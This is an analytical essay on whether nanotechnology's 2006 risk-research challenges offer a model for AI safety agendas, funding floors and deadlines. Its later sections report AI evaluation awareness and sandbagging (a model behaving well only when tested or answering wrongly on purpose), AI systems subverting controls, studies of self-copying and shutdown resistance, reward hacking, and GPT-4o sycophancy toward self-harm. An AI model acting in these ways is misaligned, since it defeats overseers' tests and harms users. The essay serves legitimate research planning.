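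Fast screening tests were supposed to reduce the need for such experiments. European projects made some progress, though not by the deadlines. In one project, nine laboratories tested six metal and silicon oxides on 12 kinds of cell culture and ranked them by hazard, with zinc oxide the most toxic. But this ranking does not establish how dangerous the materials are to people, because the lungs contain many interacting cell types and scarring can take weeks or months to develop. An expert panel that designed a cell-based substitute for 90-day inhalation tests of nanotubes described its work as a very early step.

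The predictive models had a related problem, because their developers needed large, reliable data sets. Nanoparticles also pick up a coating of proteins and other molecules inside the body, and this coating changes as they move. A model based on the particle as manufactured may therefore not describe the particle that reaches a cell. Some experiments did produce the right kind of data. Kreyling and colleagues tracked radioactively labelled titanium dioxide through rats for 28 days and found that particles entering through the lungs or gut spread very differently from those injected into a vein, but this work covered only one material. In 2011 specialists meeting in Maastricht set their own milestones for computer prediction, and a decade later the field had missed most of those too.

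Life-cycle assessment went better, partly because the goal was less exact. In 2007 Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont published the Nano Risk Framework, a six-step procedure in which a company describes its material, follows it from manufacture to disposal, assesses the risks, chooses controls, records its decision and reviews it as new evidence arrives. This gave companies a usable method four years before the deadline. However, Warheit notes that they often had to estimate exposures, so the quality of their assessments still depended on the missing measurements.

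### What the early research built

Despite Krug's findings, the money produced some useful results. In 2006 toxicologists did not know which properties of a nanomaterial they needed to report, and some of the early, exploratory work helped them find out. Researchers have since proposed minimum lists that include particle size, surface area, composition and crystal structure. NIOSH could also draw on dozens of animal studies by different groups when it set its limit for nanotubes.

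The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started a testing programme for nanomaterials in 2006, whose projects developed protocols to standardise and validate toxicity tests. In 2008 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released gold nanoparticles in three sizes as reference materials. Schulte and colleagues counted at least 18 such materials in common use at the time of their review. These materials allowed laboratories to test the same particles, as recommended in the commentary.

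This argument fairly defends the early years but only partly defends exploratory research, because the OECD programme and the reference materials were organised efforts to meet a stated need, much closer to what Maynard wanted. Many of the weak papers might have been more useful if funders had first paid for standard samples and then required every project to describe its materials properly.

Employers also found ways to protect workers without waiting for the missing science. One method, control banding, sorts materials into four levels by toxicity and likely exposure, assumes higher risk where data are missing, and assigns precautions to each level. By 2016, Schulte and colleagues knew of no human illness definitely linked to engineered nanomaterials. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were few studies of workers and diseases such as mesothelioma take decades to appear.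 No one knew how many employers followed the advice.

### A problem with materials in general

Maynard and Aitken concluded in 2016 that the remaining challenges were "not nano-specific per se". *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* (2016), published by the Institute of Occupational Medicine, which Aitken ran, quotes their suggestion that readers replace "engineered nanomaterials" with "environmental agents" in the five challenges. The goals would then be as relevant as they had been ten years earlier.

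Krug's review supports part of this view, since he attributed much of the lung inflammation to particles in general, not to their nanoscale size. Warheit likewise thought researchers had not properly settled whether nanoparticles are more hazardous than slightly larger particles of the same chemistry. If they are not, regulators could use the large body of existing data on the larger particles and avoid many new tests. But widening the goals to all environmental agents would make them harder to meet. The fibre study had succeeded by focusing narrowly on one shape of material and one disease, with a known hazard for comparison.

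## How far the model suits AI safety research

Five searches of the web and research preprints found no AI safety agenda, funding call or policy paper that cites the 2006 commentary, or US spending on nanotechnology safety, as a precedent, though so few searches could easily have missed one. Unless one turns up, the comparison between the two fields is only an analogy, and similarities between their agendas are not evidence of influence.

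People who write about AI look to older technologies for lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear precedents for governing AI. Specialists in nanotechnology risk have also exchanged lessons with other fields, but the examples in *Best Practices from Nano-Risk Analysis Relevant for Other Emerging Technologies* are synthetic biology, advanced materials and climate engineering, not AI. The phrase "grand challenge" does not help to trace influence either, because a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought uses it to mean high-stakes decisions, not research targets.

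### What Maynard carried over to AI

Maynard has compared the two technologies himself, but with a different emphasis. In 2023 he and Dudley published a commentary on AI in *Nature Nanotechnology* and summarised it for *The Conversation*. They argued that nanotechnology did well because its researchers talked early and often with people outside the field, including activists and policymakers, and that AI developers were not doing this. The White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and the Senate was hearing mostly from technical experts. In their summary, they don't list research goals or mention the 2006 challenges.

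Maynard and Dudley credit the NNI with much of this engagement, though Maynard had criticised the same initiative in 2006 for its weak control over research spending. Both views can be right, since a programme can bring people together well and still plan its research badly. For AI safety, however, the first view supports widening the group that decides what matters, while the second supports getting specialists to commit to a list of challenges with deadlines.

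Hilary Sutcliffe, who worked with members of an expert council on nanotechnology, drew a lesson that counts against the 2006 list of challenges. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), she quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished people had worried less about the "ology" and more about which hazards were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Sutcliffe calls the 100-nanometre cut-off in the usual definition of a nanomaterial a remarkably poor predictor of risk. Maynard and Aitken similarly suggested in 2016 that the challenges be widened beyond nanomaterials.

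The ten-year figure is one campaigner's guess, but the warning seems relevant. "AI safety" can refer to fake sexual images of children, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems, which have little in common as research problems. But some problems affect the whole technology. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, for example, tests for many different hazards become less reliable. Grouping hazards under "AI" is therefore better justified than grouping them by the 100-nanometre cut-off was.

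### What AI agendas contain

The ethicist Patrick Lin complained that a US government report on nanotechnology risk lacked "a budget, a timeline, and a strategy", according to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research takes slow step forward*. The best-known AI safety agendas have much the same gaps.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early AI safety research agenda. It dealt with accidents, in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend. One of its five problems was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Amodei and colleagues surveyed 170 papers and sorted the problems by where in the design process things went wrong. They also suggested experiments for each problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offered a revised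 and longer list. By then it was clear that nanotechnology had missed its 2009 deadline for an aerosol sampler, but progress on the 2016 AI list could not be checked in this way because the list set no deadlines.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had much broader backing. Its organisers combined about a dozen existing agendas into a draft, and more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore that April to discuss it. A second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also lists the most urgent research for each policy area, such as cyber misuse or child safety. Its contributors largely agreed on which research mattered but, understandably, not on how to rank it, since they included competing companies and several governments, and a strict ranking would have given some contributors' work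 low priority.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute divides these goals into questions for different disciplines and warns that the amount of detail is not a sign of importance.

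| Agenda | Ranking | Deadlines | Test of success | Money | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 commentary | None, only hints of urgency | 12 months to 15 years | Clear for some goals | None | None |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None | None | Suggested experiments | None | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No agreed order | None | None for the agenda as a whole | Calls for more, without a sum | None |
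| Alignment Project | None | None for the two goals | None for the two goals | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute and partners |

The Alignment Project attracted plenty of researchers. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Some applications were probably weak, but a list of goals meant mainly to attract researchers would not add much here. Long-term funding might add more. The institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but the project's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, and nobody could plan a ten-year challenge around funding that uncertain.

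Newer funders put the dates and tests into individual grants. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals in 2026 for projects of one to three years costing up to $5 million each. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, one aim is to explain why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its 2026 call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks reviewers to judge whether an applicant's milestones are well defined and achievable. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes its list of topics as "non-exhaustive on purpose" in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

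In Maynard's terms, most of this is exploratory research. A funder can check whether each project met its milestones, but meeting them all may not solve the problem. NSF's director argued for this approach in 2006 because he doubted that any small group could identify all the risks in advance. His argument is at least as strong for AI, where researchers often do not yet know what a good solution would look like.

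### Reserving a share of the budget

In 2008, Bart Gordon threatened to make the 10% floor for nanotechnology safety mandatory, according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008). Some AI proposals have asked for much more. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, though this doesn't measure spending.

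OpenAI made a narrower promise in 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much more capable than people, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that 20% could have become a small share of its total computing power as the company grew. A floor that applied to each year's budget, like the one proposed for nanotechnology, would not have shrunk like this.

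Nor is it easy to say how much anyone spends on AI safety now, since the public figures measure different things:

- The Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million. The total available when it announced its first grants included £5.6 million from OpenAI, so this is not all public money.
- Open Philanthropy, another philanthropic funder, expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*.
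- The Cooperative AI Foundation announced up to $10 million in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.
- NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, pledged $250 million over five years for British researchers. This is computing capacity and not grant money, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) explains.

Adding these figures up would combine cash with computing resources, and funding already awarded with funding that is only intended. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to both the Alignment Project and the Cooperative AI call, so adding its whole safety budget to theirs would count some money twice. None of the figures measures what AI companies spend on safety internally.

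Classifying the projects would be difficult, as it was for nanotechnology. LawZero, a non-profit with a grant from the Alignment Project, is building an AI system whose reasoning is easier to inspect. This would probably get the top grade on Maynard's scale, because the work is explicitly about safety. Another grant funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying a training method with more predictable results. They hope to make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour, but they will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, so a strict grader might put their project in the second grade.

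The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that methods for supervising very capable AI systems can also help companies build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. If a company had to spend a third of its research budget on safety, it would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as safety research. Any minimum for safety spending would therefore first require some version of Maynard's project-by-project count. A panel could do this for public grants by grading published descriptions, as he did, but for companies it would need access to unpublished projects.

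### Harms, secrecy and speed

Setting a deadline for a research goal is useful even if researchers miss it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability in a model. If scientists had set a deadline for developing a test that could, and missed it, regulators would know not to rely on tests to rule out that capability when deciding whether a company could release a model. When a research priority is open-ended, it is much easier to assume that somebody is about to solve the problem.

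The fibre study, nanotechnology's clearest success, built on a known harm and an established animal test, but AI safety researchers have no past case of AI escaping human control against which to check a test. They have begun to study parts of the problem, such as whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down. This makes the work more concrete, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus treats the results as early evidence about specific abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

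Other AI harms are well established, but a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to preventing them. According to the same document, the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images is comparatively mature, and the greater need is for companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Its contributors also believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A new research deadline would do little to address such problems. The 2006 format seems most useful where people understand the harm but lack a tool for measuring or preventing it.

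The model is also harder to apply to AI because much of the research is privately owned. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts federal nanotechnology funding at a little over $45 billion since 2001, and investment in AI, most of it private, at ten times that or more. Maynard could ask Congress to redirect a public programme. But AI companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access, so outside researchers may not know which problems those models have.

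This also gives public funders a reason to choose targets carefully. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines what companies are likely to study, which could help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work companies would do anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly asks whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve an applicant's problem. Maynard and his co-authors did not separate work that industry would do from work it would neglect.

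AI also changes too quickly for a 15-year plan. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists, among the past year's developments, new models that abruptly increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A three-year grant that began in summer 2026 would end in 2029, when the models its researchers first studied would probably be long out of date.

This is a good argument against long deadlines, but not against all deadlines. An aerosol sampler would still have been useful in 2016, because factories were still making nanomaterials, but a late test for an AI model may be useless. The Singapore contributors thought better evaluations of dangerous capabilities could be critical within several months, yet they set no deadline for them and assigned nobody to produce them. Goals of six to 18 months, with a yearly review, would suit AI better. The Singapore agenda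 already changed noticeably in a year, when its organisers made society's ability to withstand AI failures a fourth main area of research.

A deadline also does not make a goal realistic. Sutcliffe mentions that in 2004 the US National Cancer Institute hoped to use nanotechnology to eliminate death and suffering from cancer by 2015.

### An AI problem in the 2006 form

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a suitable problem to try. A model that behaves well only during tests could look safe when it is not. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its test results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

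The Singapore document suggests removing clues that a model is being tested. The table shows this as a goal in the style of the 2006 nanotechnology challenges, with the budget and owner they lacked. All the details are illustrative.

| Part | Proposed goal |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | A set of safety tests for AI agents that looks like ordinary use |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Test | Mix records of 1,000 tests with records of 1,000 real tasks. An AI classifier trained on other examples must identify no more than 55% correctly |
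| Budget | $5 million: $2.8 million for seven researchers, $1.5 million for computing and $0.7 million for an independent check |
| Owner | UK AI Security Institute, with real records from AI companies |

Guessing would give a score of about 50%. With 2,000 records, luck would usually move it by only about two percentage points either way, so a score above 55% would mean the tests still contained clues. The budget matches the most Schmidt Sciences offers for one project. The UK institute is a plausible owner because it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

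Writing the goal in this form means choosing how to check whether test records can be told apart from records of real use, which "managing evaluation awareness" leaves open. Researchers can train a separate classifier to find the clues. Asking the model itself which records came from tests would be simpler, but a model trying to hide its awareness could pass by answering wrongly on purpose. Writing the goal this way also makes it clear that the institute could not do the work alone, since only the companies have enough records of real use, and they would have to protect their customers' privacy before sharing any.

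Some difficulties would remain even if the institute met the goal. Safety researchers often want to know what a model would do in a rare and dangerous situation, such as when it finds a way to disable its own monitoring. The rarity of the situation may suggest a test, however realistic the details are. A more capable model released in 2028 might also detect clues that the 2027 classifier missed. Developers could even train on the published tests, which would teach their models to recognise them. Toxicologists did not have this problem, because nanotubes do not change in response to a toxicity test.

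Passing a test would not show that a model was safe, either. Tests find only some of a model's bad behaviour and may miss the worst of it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch that a version of GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

The 2006 form would better suit another problem in the Singapore document. Researchers still lack basic measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. The measures the contributors suggest include how companies divide research work between people and AI, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. A government could ask companies to publish their division of work every three months, starting within six months, once officials had defined what counts as research work. Counting subversion would be harder, because companies can report only the incidents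 they detect.
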